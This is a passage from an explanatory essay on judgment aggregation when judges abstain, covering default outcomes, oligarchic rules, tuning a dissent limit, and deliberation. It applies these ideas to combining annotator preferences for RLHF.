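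*Judgment Aggregation with Abstentions* (2013) proposes a rule based on a hierarchy of judges who may abstain, and argues that the rule's weakly oligarchic character is "by no means a negative result". Such a rule may suit a court with senior and junior judges better than a survey of the public.

### Acting on an undecided result

Many groups have to act even when they have reached no collective judgment. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that their method does not suit elections, which must produce one winner. In other cases, an undecided result leaves a default in place, such as the existing law after a void referendum. For a language model, the default may be its behaviour before RLHF, since two outputs with equal rewards should keep the relative odds they had then.

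A default can overrule more people than the limit on dissent would allow, because the limit applies only to the ranking, not to the action that follows. Suppose three of five judges prefer a new policy and two prefer the old one. If the ranking can favor a policy only when at most one judge in five disagrees, the comparison is undecided, and the old policy stays by default against the wishes of three judges.

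Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, analyse oligarchies that fill every gap with a default. The group departs from a default judgment only if all the oligarchs reject it, so any one of them can keep it. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes the result for two premises and their conjunction, as in the court's case. If the group must answer every question, under mild constraints the only consistent rules that decide each proposition separately are oligarchies that answer "true" when every oligarch does and "false" otherwise. A single oligarch could then block a finding of liability. Choosing a default gives an advantage to the people who prefer it.

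Decision-makers can sometimes adapt to the undecided comparisons instead. Kadekodi and colleagues consider a funder with enough money for three proposals. The funder can look for the lowest limit on dissent at which exactly three proposals reach the top tier. If no limit gives three, the funder can fund fewer proposals or increase the budget.

An undecided comparison can also show where to collect more judgments. In the five-judge example, with a limit of one in five, a single answer from judge 5 could settle the order of A and B. An analyst can find such pairs by counting the objections with and without the blanks. If the recorded objections to both orders already exceed the limit, filling in the blanks will not settle the order, because the judges disagree or see a tie.

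Discussion might then change some minds. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating the lack of a single winner as a sign that a group needs to deliberate further. Gärdenfors cites the political theorist Jon Elster's more ambitious hope that rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, which would remove the need for a rule to combine them.

Annotators who work separately cannot settle their differences this way, but a developer can send contested pairs to a person or panel. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) offers methods for identifying them. A stricter limit on dissent gives more power to whoever decides the contested pairs. For the computer science departments, that person or panel would have had to settle 95.5% of the pairs.
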